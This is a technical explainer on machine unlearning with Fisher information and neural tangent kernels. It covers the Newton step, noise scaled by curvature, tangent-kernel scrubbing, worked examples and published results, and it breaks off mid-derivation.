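# Machine unlearning with Fisher information and neural tangent kernels: assumptions, data needs and sensitivity to settings

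## What unlearning requires, and what the Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel measure

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to delete their data, but a model trained on those records still carries information from them after they are deleted from the database. A model's owners may also want to remove mislabelled or biased examples. Deleting the examples and retraining from scratch works, but training a large modern network can take weeks and cost millions of dollars (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022, *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*).

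Mercuri and colleagues call unlearning exact when the resulting model has the same distribution as one retrained from scratch without the deleted data, and approximate when the method allows some difference between the two in order to run faster. Methods built on the Fisher information matrix or the neural tangent kernel are approximate. They compute derivatives at one setting of a trained model's weights and use them to extrapolate to the weights that retraining would have produced. Roughly, the Fisher matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its weights, and the tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one example changes the prediction for another.

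### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. Unlearning methods are judged against a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training starts from random weights and visits the data in random order, it can produce many different retrained models. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes strong unlearning, where the distribution of the weights comes close to that of retrained models, from weak unlearning, where only the outputs have to match and the weights may still contain information about the forget set.

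Requests to forget come in three common forms, called forgetting scenarios. A request may cover a whole class, such as every picture of a rocket; a subclass, such as the rockets within a broader class of vehicles; or examples drawn at random from all the training data. The right result depends heavily on the scenario, as figures in Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup's *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) show. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on the CIFAR collections of small labelled photographs, and then retrained it without the forget set.

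| Forget set | Original model's accuracy on it | Retrained model's accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|
| Class: rocket, one of 100 classes | 80.90% | 0.00% |
| Subclass: rocket, within a class of vehicles | 79.34% | 10.74% |
| Subclass: sea, within a broader class | 96.27% | 91.47% |
| 100 random images, ten classes | 95.30% | 94.10% |

After unlearning, a model's accuracy on the forget set should match that of a model retrained without that set, which is 0% only in the first row of the table. A network trained without any images labelled "rocket" never learns to give that answer. But a network trained without sea pictures still gets most of them right, because they resemble other images in the same broad class, and a hundred random images look much like the thousands that remain. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) reports a similar result for removing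 100 images from a single class. The retrained model misclassified only 15.3% of the forgotten images in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10.

Unusual outputs on the forgotten data could also reveal what was removed, which the literature calls the Streisand effect. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work, in which a model recognises other aircraft but labels a Boeing as a mushroom. A model that had never trained on the Boeing would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the mistake suggests that someone tried to erase the picture. Golatkar and colleagues observed a subtler version. They fine-tuned a network with random labels on the forget set and measured the entropy of its outputs, which is higher when the predictions are less certain. On the forgotten images, the entropy clustered near the value for pure guessing, whereas the retrained model was less confident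 than the original but its outputs were still far from uniform.

The usual way to look for such traces is a membership inference attack, which tries to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*). Models tend to be more confident on examples from their training data, and an attacker can train a second classifier to detect the difference. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) train this classifier to tell retain-set images from test images by output entropy alone, then apply it to the forget set. Forgetting is incomplete if the score is higher than the retrained model's, while a lower score suggests the Streisand effect.

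Here too, the target is the retrained model's score, not zero. In the random-image scenario of Foster and colleagues, the attack flagged 74.22% of the forgotten images as training data for the retrained model, which had never trained on them. The attack is plainly poor at this job, so its score is meaningful only in comparison with the retrained model's. One rival method, which relabels the forget set at random and continues training, brought the score down to 25.18%. That is further from the standard, even though a lower score looks like better privacy. Matching the retrained model's score doesn't prove forgetting either, because it rules out only one attack on the outputs.

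### The Newton step

If the retrained model is the target, the direct approach is to calculate where its weights lie. Let w be the weights at the end of ordinary training and L the loss on the retain set. Write g for the gradient of L at w, and B for its Hessian at w, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For a small move d, the loss is approximately quadratic:

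L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀBd

The right-hand side has slope g + Bd. If B is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the minimum lies where the slope is zero:

d = −B⁻¹g

This is the Newton step. With a single weight it is just the gradient divided by the curvature, with the sign reversed.

An example with one weight shows the whole procedure. Fitting a single value w to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the sum of squared differences gives their mean, 4. To forget the 10, we first compute the retain-set gradient at w = 4, which is (4 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 6. Each remaining number contributes 1 to the curvature, so the curvature is 3. The step is −6/3 = −2, which moves w to 2. This is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so retraining from scratch would give the same value.

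The same step can be computed without the other three numbers. At the minimum of the full loss the total gradient is zero, so the retain-set gradient is the negative of the forget-set gradient. The 10 contributes 4 − 10 = −6, so the other three together contribute 6. The retain-set curvature is the curvature for all the data minus that for the forgotten number, or 4 − 1 = 3. Golatkar and colleagues use this gradient identity to show that someone who saved the Hessian at the end of training could compute the step later without the retain set. The identity depends on training having reached a minimum.

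The answer is exact because a sum of squares is quadratic, and one Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic from any starting point. Golatkar and colleagues prove more generally that if the losses are quadratic and training has converged, the Newton step turns the trained weights into the retrained ones. A neural network's loss is only approximately quadratic, and only near the current weights. So they also assume stability, meaning that training with and without the forget set, from the same random seed, ends at nearby weights. Stability is more plausible when the forget set is small and when training starts from a pretrained network, which is why their experiments use pretraining.

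### From the Hessian to the Fisher matrix

For a network the Hessian is hard to use. It has one row and one column per weight, so for ResNet-18 it would have about 120 trillion entries. It also need not be positive definite, and a Newton step through a region that curves downwards can head for a saddle or a maximum. The Fisher information matrix deals with the sign problem. For each input x, suppose the label y is a random draw from the model's own predicted probabilities, take the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, and form its outer product with itself. The Fisher matrix is the expected value of that product, summed over the inputs:

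F = Σ E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model

The Fisher matrix is a sum of outer products, so the curvature it describes is never negative. Some authors average instead of summing, which only changes the scale. The matrix gives the curvature of the divergence between the model's current predictions and its predictions after a small change of weights. In directions where this curvature is large, a small change of weights changes the predictions a lot.

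How far F can stand in for the Hessian depends on a term it leaves out. For squared error, with f the model's output and r = f − y its error on an example, the Hessian is

H = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + Σ r ∇²f

and the Fisher matrix is the first sum. The two agree if the model is linear in its weights, because then ∇²f is zero, or if it fits every training example perfectly, because then every r is zero. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give the corresponding result for a wider class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with a bound on the gap that shrinks as the errors do. This is good news for unlearning, which takes place after training, when errors on the retain set are usually small.

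Much software uses the name "Fisher" for the empirical Fisher, which replaces labels drawn from the model with the labels in the dataset. The empirical Fisher is not a sampled estimate of the true Fisher, because the dataset's labels do not come from the model's distribution. In the earlier example with three retained numbers and w = 4, the model can be treated as a normal distribution with variance 1. A label drawn from the model has an expected squared distance of 1 from w, so the true Fisher is 3, the same as the Hessian. The empirical Fisher uses the actual distances and is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Dividing the gradient by 14 gives a step of −0.43 and an estimate of 3.57, so most of the influence of the 10 remains.

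Kunstner and colleagues identify three conditions for the true and empirical Fisher to agree: the model must be able to represent the true distribution of the labels, there must be enough data relative to its capacity, and the weights must be at the minimum. Large networks generally fail the condition on data. They fit their training examples almost perfectly, so the gradient for each real label goes to zero, and so does the empirical Fisher. Suppose a two-way classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Measured at the classifier's output, before the final conversion to a probability, the true Fisher is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.01² = 0.0001, a factor of 99. At a probability of 0.6, the factor is only 1.5. The empirical Fisher therefore gives most of its weight to the examples the model fits worst.

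The empirical Fisher remains the common choice for ranking weights by importance. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) attribute this to its needing less computation. Kunstner and colleagues dispute that advantage, because drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. A wrong overall scale may not harm a ranking, but it gives a Newton step the wrong length.

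Either version is as large as the Hessian, so practical methods usually keep only the diagonal, one number per weight. To compute it, they square the gradient of each example and add up the results, which Li and colleagues estimate takes about as much computation as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have curvature 2 and gradient 3, with an interaction term of 1. The full Newton step moves each by −1. The diagonal step moves each by −1.5, overshooting by half, because it ignores that moving one weight also reduces the other's gradient. Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal too crude for a Newton step on deep networks and instead used it to set how much random noise to add to each weight.

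### Linearisation and the tangent kernel

The Newton step approximates the loss. It is also possible to approximate the network, replacing its output by a first-order expansion around some fixed weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

This linearisation is a straight-line function of the weights, though still a complicated function of the input x. Training it with squared error has a solution in closed form, and the central quantity in that solution is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For two inputs x and x′ it is the inner product of their output gradients:

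K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A small gradient step on x′ changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′). If K(x, x′) is zero, learning x′ does not change the output at x. The kernel matrix has one row for each combination of training example and output class, so its size depends on the data, not on the number of weights. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, the matrix has 250 billion entries.

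In an ordinary network, the gradients change during training, so the kernel changes too. Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel doesn't depend on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, with squared error and a small enough learning rate, the gap between the outputs of the real network and its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. They also found close agreement at finite width, including in a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer trained on all of CIFAR-10. The agreement weakened as the dataset grew, and with cross-entropy loss it could become much worse late in training.

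Networks used in practice are often far from this limit. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when a model behaves like its linearisation. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a widened VGG-11, a standard image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with normal training and 61.7% in the lazy regime; a widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The gap arises because a normally trained network adapts its internal representations to the task, which also changes its kernel. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) finds that the regime depends on the scale of the network's output multiplied by the square root of its width. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise describes practical networks as often operating far from the lazy limit. However, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent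 Kernel* (2025) argues that even lazy networks have features that evolve, given a suitable definition of "feature".

These results count against linearising a network around random starting weights. They are weaker evidence against linearising it for fine-tuning, which is what Golatkar and colleagues do for unlearning. Golatkar and colleagues expand around pretrained weights, on the grounds that useful features are already in place and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. This has to be tested for each network and cannot be inferred from the infinite-width limit.

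### Two predictions from the same derivatives

The output gradients of the retained examples form the rows of a matrix J. For a linearised network with squared error, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both JᵀJ, and the tangent kernel is JJᵀ, so the two approaches use the same derivatives but multiply them in a different order. Golatkar and colleagues show that both give the same retrained weights when there are more examples than weights and JᵀJ is invertible.

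Deep networks usually have more weights than examples, in which case JᵀJ has no inverse. Many settings of the weights fit the retain set equally well, and the Hessian does not determine which of them training would reach. For example, consider a model with two weights that starts training at (0, 0), where the retained example requires w₁ + w₂ = 4 and the forgotten example requires w₁ = 4. Training on both ends at (4, 0). Training on the retained example alone moves both weights equally and ends at (2, 2). But at (4, 0) the retained example already fits perfectly, so its gradient is zero and a Newton step does not change the weights. Damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix so that an inverse exists, does not help because the gradient is still zero. The kernel calculation takes the starting point into account and gives a shift of (−2, +2), which leads to the retrained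 weights.

The Newton step and the kernel shift are both extrapolations. The Newton step uses derivatives at the trained weights and the kernel shift uses derivatives at the pretrained weights, but neither uses any measurement at the weights that retraining would reach. If retraining without the forget set would have ended in a distant part of weight space, both predictions will be wrong, and the derivatives alone won't show the error.

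## Fisher forgetting: adding noise scaled by curvature

Fisher forgetting adds random noise to a model's trained weights to hide the error in an extrapolated estimate of the weights that retraining would have produced. With enough noise, an observer could not tell whether the weights came from retraining. Too much noise ruins the model, so the method adds most of it to weights with low curvature, which can change a lot before the predictions do. Golatkar and colleagues introduced the method in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (CVPR 2020). The version they ran on deep networks differs from the one they derived, and the differences affect every setting that a user has to choose.

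### Forgetting as indistinguishable weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute anything from them. Golatkar and colleagues call each such computation a readout function. Examples are the model's confidence on one image and the time the model takes to relearn that image. Scrubbing applies a function S to the weights so that no readout function reveals more about the forget set than the retain set would reveal anyway. Scrubbing cannot prevent an attacker who knows that a model recognises faces from guessing that the forgotten images show people with two eyes.

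The definition compares two distributions of weights by their KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[log P(w) − log Q(w)], with w drawn from P

P is the distribution of S(w) after training on all the data, and Q is the distribution of S₀(w) after training on the retain set alone. The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. S₀ may also add noise, but it must not depend on the forget set. Otherwise S could leave the weights unchanged while S₀ ignored its input and trained a new model on all the data, and the divergence would be zero even though the model had forgotten nothing.

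Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence between the results of a readout never exceeds the divergence between the weights. A small divergence between the weights therefore protects even against attacks not yet invented. This requirement is still weaker than differential privacy, which limits the influence of every record during training. Fisher forgetting has to hide only the chosen forget set, and only after training, so the owner can train the model in the ordinary way.

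Replacing all the weights with a constant would satisfy the definition perfectly and leave a useless model. So the method minimises a sum of two terms, which Golatkar and colleagues call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

E[L(S(w))] + λ KL(P ‖ Q)

As before, L is the loss on the retain set. The setting λ is the penalty for each nat of remaining information, in units of loss. A larger λ causes more forgetting and more damage.

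### A bound for each random seed

The KL term is hard to compute because nobody knows the distribution of a deep network's weights over all possible random seeds. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the local forgetting bound, which takes the divergence for each seed separately and averages the results. With the seed fixed, training is deterministic. It ends at w with all the data and at w′ without the forget set. Let h(w) be the trained weights after any deterministic correction, and add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to both models. Then

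KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ½ E[(h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′)]

The bound is small if the correction brings the weights close to w′, or if the noise is large in the direction of the remaining gap.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose training ends at 0 or 10 with equal probability, with or without the forget set, but removing the forget set swaps which seeds lead to which value. The two distributions are identical, so there is no information about the forget set to remove, yet the two results for each seed differ by 10. The bound is useful only under the stability assumption.

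For quadratic losses the correction can be exact, even if training stopped before reaching the minimum. Write A for the Hessian of the full loss and B for that of the retain loss. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, then A is enough to run it backwards to the starting weights, and B is enough to run it forwards again without the forget set:

h(w) = w + e^(−Bt) e^(At) d + e^(−Bt) (dᵣ − d) − dᵣ

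Here d and dᵣ are the displacements of the current weights from the minima of the full loss and the retain loss. (The main text of the paper prints the bracket with the opposite sign. The proof in its appendix has the version above, which correctly leaves the weights alone at t = 0.)

In the earlier example of fitting one value to 1, 2, 3 and 10, A is 4 and B is 3. If training starts at 0 and stops at t = 0.25, the value reaches 2.53. Running the training backwards returns the value to 0, and running it forwards on only 1, 2 and 3 brings it to 1.06, the same result as retraining for that long. A Newton step would instead go to 2, which retraining reaches only at convergence. As training time increases, the formula approaches the Newton step.

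Golatkar and colleagues tested this on logistic regression by forgetting one of the two clusters that made up a class. They trained 100 times with different seeds to estimate the two distributions directly. Scrubbing made the distributions overlap almost perfectly, with less than 1 nat between them. The loss was not quadratic and the training was ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so the method worked despite some violation of its assumptions. But the model was tiny, and the time-dependent formula was essential because training had stopped after ten epochs.

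### How much noise to add

For larger models the correction will miss. Golatkar and colleagues suppose that it misses the retrained weights by a random error with covariance Σₕ, and that the retain loss is quadratic around the corrected weights. Noise with covariance Σ then raises the expected loss by ½ tr(BΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the bound on the divergence becomes ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σₕ). Minimising the first plus λ times the second gives the condition

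ΣBΣ = λΣₕ

For a single weight with curvature b, error variance σ² and noise variance s, the quantity to minimise is ½bs + ½λσ²/s, which is smallest at s = σ√(λ/b). A weight gets less noise if its curvature is high, because noise there raises the loss more, and more noise if its expected error is large, because a larger error takes more noise to hide.

The error is unknown in practice, so Golatkar and colleagues assume that it is isotropic, with the same variance σₕ² in every direction. The best covariance is then √(λσₕ²) B^(−1/2). A covariance is a squared quantity, so the multiplier on the noise itself is B^(−1/4). With g for the retain-set gradient and n for standard normal noise, the full procedure is a noisy Newton step:

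S(w) = w − B⁻¹g + (λσₕ²)^(1/4) B^(−1/4) n

In the mean example, using noise alone gives a much higher retain loss than retraining. The trained weight is 4 and the retrained weight is 2, so without the Newton step the noise has to mask a gap of 2. The bound is ½ × 2²/s, where s is the noise variance. It equals 1 nat at s = 2, the optimal variance for λ = 3. The retain loss at w = 4 is already 7, and the noise adds ½ × 3 × 2 = 3, for an expected loss of 10. Retraining gives a loss of 1, and so does the Newton step, which needs no noise here.

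One nat is also weak protection. An attacker who knows that the candidates are 4 and 2 can guess that the 10 was in the training data whenever the noisy weight is above 3, and will be right 76% of the time. Reducing that to 55% would require a noise variance of about 63, which would give an expected loss of about 102.

### What changed for deep networks

Golatkar and colleagues dropped the Newton step and kept only the noise because the diagonal Fisher was too crude for the step. The diagonal suits noise better because, if the noise on each weight is independent, Σ is diagonal and tr(BΣ) contains only the diagonal entries of B. Interactions between weights affect a Newton step but not the average loss under independent noise. Without the step, h(w) is just w, so the noise has to hide the whole distance between the trained and retrained weights, as in the mean example.

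The derived formula then became w + (λσₕ²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n, with F computed on the retain set. However, the paper's appendix reports that F^(−1/2) worked better than F^(−1/4). A weight with a curvature of 0.0001 gets 10 times as much noise as a weight with a curvature of 1 under the derived exponent, and 100 times as much under the empirical one. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar and colleagues treat the new exponent as standard and give the noise covariance as λF⁻¹.

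They offer no derivation for it, but a likely explanation is that the error is not isotropic. A weight in a flat direction can drift a long way during training because moving it barely changes the loss. If the error variance is proportional to 1/b instead of constant, the one-weight formula above gives a noise variance that is also proportional to 1/b, which corresponds to the exponent −1/2. On this reading, the experiments favoured −1/2 because retraining moves flat weights further than steep ones.

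The scale of the noise is harder to justify. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that σₕ² is generally unknown and always appears multiplied by λ, so they combine the two into one setting. Their paper gives the formula's exponent as −1/4, but their code follows the empirical changes in the original paper's appendix. Golatkar and colleagues fixed λ at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both their noise methods.

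The amount of noise that number produces depends on the formula and on how the Fisher matrix is scaled. For a weight with curvature 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.027 under the derived formula (taking σₕ as 1) and 0.0007 under the covariance λF⁻¹. Software may either sum the Fisher matrix over examples or average it. For 50,000 images, that choice changes the noise by a factor of 15 under the exponent −1/4 and 224 under −1/2. A recent comparison on CIFAR-10, *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), uses a noise scale of 7 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventh of the original value, and describes the noise in terms of the fourth root of the Fisher matrix. The two values are comparable only if the exponent and the scaling also match.

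With either exponent, the formula also fails for a weight that has no effect on the retain set. The weight's Fisher score is zero, so the formula gives infinite noise, and an implementation has to cap it. For a network with many nearly unused weights, the cap is another setting to choose.

### Variational forgetting

The Fisher matrix describes the loss at a single point, and may mislead if the loss surface is irregular. Golatkar and colleagues therefore also tried learning the noise directly. Their variational forgetting minimises

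E[L(w + n)] − λ log |Σ|, with n drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σ

The determinant |Σ| measures the volume of the noise cloud. Because the direction of the retrained weights is unknown, the method spreads the noise as widely as it can in all directions, but adds less where noise raises the retain loss. It learns the noise scales by ordinary gradient descent, writing each noise value as a scale times a standard random draw.

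If the loss is quadratic, the minimum has a closed form, Σ = 2λB⁻¹. The noise multiplier is therefore proportional to B^(−1/2), the same exponent that worked better for Fisher forgetting. A weight with curvature b then adds ½ × b × 2λ/b = λ to the expected loss, whatever the value of b.

Reusing the same λ on a larger network is therefore a problem. At λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a million weights add 0.5 to the loss, and the 11 million weights of a full-size ResNet-18 add 5.5. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives an average cross-entropy of 2.3. Fisher forgetting with covariance λF⁻¹ adds half as much per weight and depends on network size in the same way. The quadratic approximation would fail long before the loss rose this much, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that λ should shrink as the network grows.

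### Does training stay close without the forget set?

Without the Newton step, the method depends heavily on stability. Golatkar and colleagues' main evidence for stability is a plot of the retain loss along the straight line from the original model to the retrained one, extended beyond both ends. The loss is convex and almost flat along this line, which fits the assumption of a locally quadratic loss.

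The plot shows at least one direction where noise does little harm to the model and hides exactly the information that should be forgotten. But finding that direction requires a retrained model. Fisher forgetting has to spread its noise over all the weights, and the plot gives little evidence about the effect of noise in other directions.

The experimental set-up also favoured stability. Golatkar and colleagues started both models from the same pretrained weights, used no data augmentation, and froze the running averages in the network's normalisation layers during fine-tuning. They report that pretraining greatly improved the forgetting bound and leave forgetting without pretraining as an open challenge.

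Later work supports their caution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between the two final networks. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier. The same change 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

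Pretrained image networks were far more stable, and pretraining on CIFAR-100 then fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, as Golatkar and colleagues did, was more stable than the reverse. Pretraining had a less predictable effect on language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a text model, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. More pretraining also reduced stability in some experiments with OLMo, a larger language model.

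These results do not measure the stability that Fisher forgetting needs, because they come from changing a weight once, whereas removing training examples alters the gradient in every epoch. They do show that a shared seed guarantees very little stability for a network trained from scratch, and that pretraining is a reasonable remedy for images but an uncertain one for text.

### What data the method needs

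The Fisher matrix in the noise comes from the retain set, so computing it normally takes a pass over all the retained examples. The abstract of *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* nevertheless describes scrubbing as not requiring "access to the data originally used for training". As with the Newton step, an owner who saved the curvature at the end of training can avoid the pass over the retained examples by subtracting the forget set's share. For the diagonal Fisher, that means saving one number per weight.

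The owner has to do this before any request arrives. The saved numbers also apply only to the weights at the end of the original training, so they go out of date after the first scrubbing or any further fine-tuning. Variational forgetting can't use this shortcut because it evaluates the retain loss at many noisy settings of the weights.

In general, unlearning requires some stored information. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves for several standard learning algorithms that no useful method can always match retraining if it has only the trained model and the forget set. The mean example shows why. When the model is 4 and the request is to forget a 10, the right answer is 2 if the data had four numbers and 3 if it had seven. Saving the curvature is enough here, because it equals the number of examples.

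Other models lose more of the information needed for deletion. Radić and colleagues consider a classifier that places its boundary at the leftmost positive example. Deleting that example should move the boundary to the next one, but the model never stored that example's position. To handle any request for up to m deletions, such a model would have to store an amount of information proportional to m, whereas ordinary training stores only one point.

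Memory can be an obstacle even when the data are available. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) reports that the original implementation of Fisher forgetting needed a huge amount of memory. The paper instead uses a less memory-intensive estimate of the Fisher matrix from elastic weight consolidation, a technique for preserving a network's performance on old tasks while it learns new ones.

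Both models in the bound start from the same pretrained weights, so the bound doesn't cover information those weights already contain. The forget set therefore must not overlap with the pretraining data. If someone's photograph was used in pretraining, Fisher forgetting gives that person no guarantee, however much noise it adds.

Checking the result takes the most data. The bound compares the scrubbed model with a retrained one, so Golatkar and colleagues had to train a second model on the retain set, with the same seed, and add noise to it too. In theory they should have averaged over many seeds, but they used only one. An owner who cannot retrain can still run Fisher forgetting, but cannot calculate the bound on how much information remains.

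### The original results

For the main experiments, Golatkar and colleagues used a small version of All-CNN, a convolutional image classifier. They pretrained it on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, or pretrained it on the faces of 100 celebrities and fine-tuned it on the faces of ten others. The model then had to forget either all of class 5, chosen at random, or 100 images from that class. The table gives averages over three seeds. Before scrubbing, the test error was 10.2% on faces and 14.4% on CIFAR-10, and the models made no errors on their training data.

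| Request | Model | Test error | Error on forget set | Error on retain set | Bound (thousands of nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 100 images | Retrained | 10.3% | 15.3% | 0.0% | |
| | Fisher | 14.5% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.3 |
| | Variational | 13.7% | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.0 |
| Faces, whole class | Retrained | 18.4% | 100% | 0.0% | |
| | Fisher | 21.0% | 100% | 3.3% | 13.2 |
| | Variational | 20.9% | 100% | 2.8% | 12.0 |
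| CIFAR-10, 100 images | Retrained | 14.6% | 19.3% | 0.0% | |
| | Fisher | 19.8% | 23.3% | 8.0% | 33.4 |
| | Variational | 20.9% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10, whole class | Retrained | 21.1% | 100% | 0.0% | |
| | Fisher | 23.7% | 100% | 2.6% | 458.1 |
| | Variational | 22.8% | 100% | 2.3% | 371.5 |

Both methods worked best at forgetting a whole class, which they removed completely while coming within about three percentage points of the retrained model's test error. This is the case in which noise scaled by the retain set's Fisher matrix can be selective. For example, one network trained to read handwritten digits had filters that responded specifically to the digit 5. Their weights matter little for the other digits, so they have low Fisher values on the retain set and receive a lot of noise.

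However, a simple method did better on these error rates: fine-tuning with the sign of the gradient reversed for the forgotten class. It also reached 100% error on that class, and it made no errors on the retain set. Golatkar and colleagues argue that this method only hides the information, because the model could relearn the class very quickly. Models scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed. The fast relearning is good evidence that gradient reversal leaves information behind. The slower relearning is weaker evidence that Fisher forgetting removes it, because noise damages the whole network and some of the relearning time may go into repairing it.

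With only 100 images to forget, the damage was greater. On CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting raised the test error from 14.4% to 19.8% and the error on the retain set from zero to 8%. The error on the forgotten images was 23.3%, which looks close to the retrained model's 19.3%. Variational forgetting left a lower error on the forgotten images (6.3%) than on the retained ones (8.8%). The same happened with a slimmed-down ResNet-18 on faces (3.0% against 11.7%). Noise aimed at the forgotten images would not leave them with a lower error than the retained images.

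This follows from the formula, in which the forget set affects the noise only by its absence from the retain set. Leaving out 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images barely changes the Fisher score of most weights, so two separate requests of this size would produce almost the same noise. For such requests, the method comes close to adding noise to the whole model regardless of which images it is meant to forget.

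The information bounds are also very loose. For the CIFAR-10 class, the bound is 458,000 nats, or about 83 kilobytes, as much as 27 uncompressed CIFAR images. In the mean example, a single nat was enough for an attacker to guess right three times out of four. With an upper bound this large, the theory cannot rule out that the information is still there, but the bound is not evidence that it is. The bounds are loose partly because they cover every difference between the weights, including differences that never affect an output. In an experiment that increased the forget set from one image to all 404 in a class of faces, the bound grew with the set at a fixed λ. Raising λ lowered the bound but caused more errors on the retained images.

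*Forgetting Outside the Box*, by Golatkar and colleagues, attributes the damage to the lack of a step towards the retrained weights. The trained and retrained weights were far apart, so Fisher forgetting needed a lot of noise to cover the gap, and the noise also erased what the network had learned about the retain set. The paper restores the step, calculating it with the neural tangent kernel. Later independent tests also found failures in Fisher forgetting.

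## Tangent-kernel scrubbing: computing the shift to the retrained weights

Tangent-kernel scrubbing, the method in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, calculates a shift towards the retrained weights and then adds noise to mask the remaining error. Golatkar and colleagues treat fine-tuning as training a linear model, for which an exact formula gives the final weights. They evaluate this formula with and without the forget set and take the difference as the shift.

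### Why curvature cannot locate the retrained weights

In the earlier example with two weights, many settings of the weights fit the retained data equally well, so the Hessian could not determine where training would end. Golatkar and colleagues call the directions that connect such settings the null space. The Hessian is zero along these directions, so it is degenerate, meaning it has no inverse.

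The problem is common in practice. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, for a two-layer convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing. Many were zero or nearly zero, and the number of directions with any curvature fell during training.

The two standard repairs are the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with exactly zero curvature and divides by the curvature in the rest, and damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature before dividing. Both can produce very large steps. If a gradient of 0.001 remains in a direction with curvature 0.000001, the pseudoinverse moves the weights by 1,000, and damping of 0.0001 still moves them by about 10. In experiments by Bui and colleagues, both repairs ruined the model unless they were carefully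 tuned. Their alternative adds a penalty proportional to the cube of the step's length, so the damping grows automatically with the distance moved, given a bound on how fast the Hessian changes. But this method still only minimizes the retain loss, which is the same at every point in the null space.

The training process supplies the missing information. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training examples' gradients to the weights. In a linearised network these gradients never change, so the final weights equal the starting weights plus a combination of fixed, known vectors. If the kernel matrix is invertible, exactly one such combination fits every target, and it gives the fitting solution closest to the starting weights. The kernel calculation can therefore find where in the null space training ends, provided the starting weights are known.

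### Deriving the shift

Let w₀ be the pretrained weights. Each row of the matrix J is the gradient at w₀ of one network output on one retained example, and G is the corresponding matrix for the forget set. The vector e contains the targets for the retained examples minus the network's outputs at w₀, and u contains the same differences for the forget set.

Training on the retain set alone moves the weights by Jᵀc, for some list of coefficients c. To fit the targets, the move has to change the retained outputs by e, so JJᵀc = e. The retrained weights are therefore

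w′ = w₀ + Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e

Lee and colleagues give the same solution for squared error and training to convergence. Training on all the data also uses the forgotten gradients, so it ends at

w = w₀ + Jᵀa + Gᵀb

with coefficients a and b that fit both sets. Golatkar and colleagues find the difference w′ − w by inverting the full kernel matrix in blocks. A shorter argument leads to the same factors.

Both solutions fit the retained examples exactly, so moving from one to the other cannot change any retained output. The shift must therefore be at right angles to every retained gradient. The projection matrix

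P = I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J

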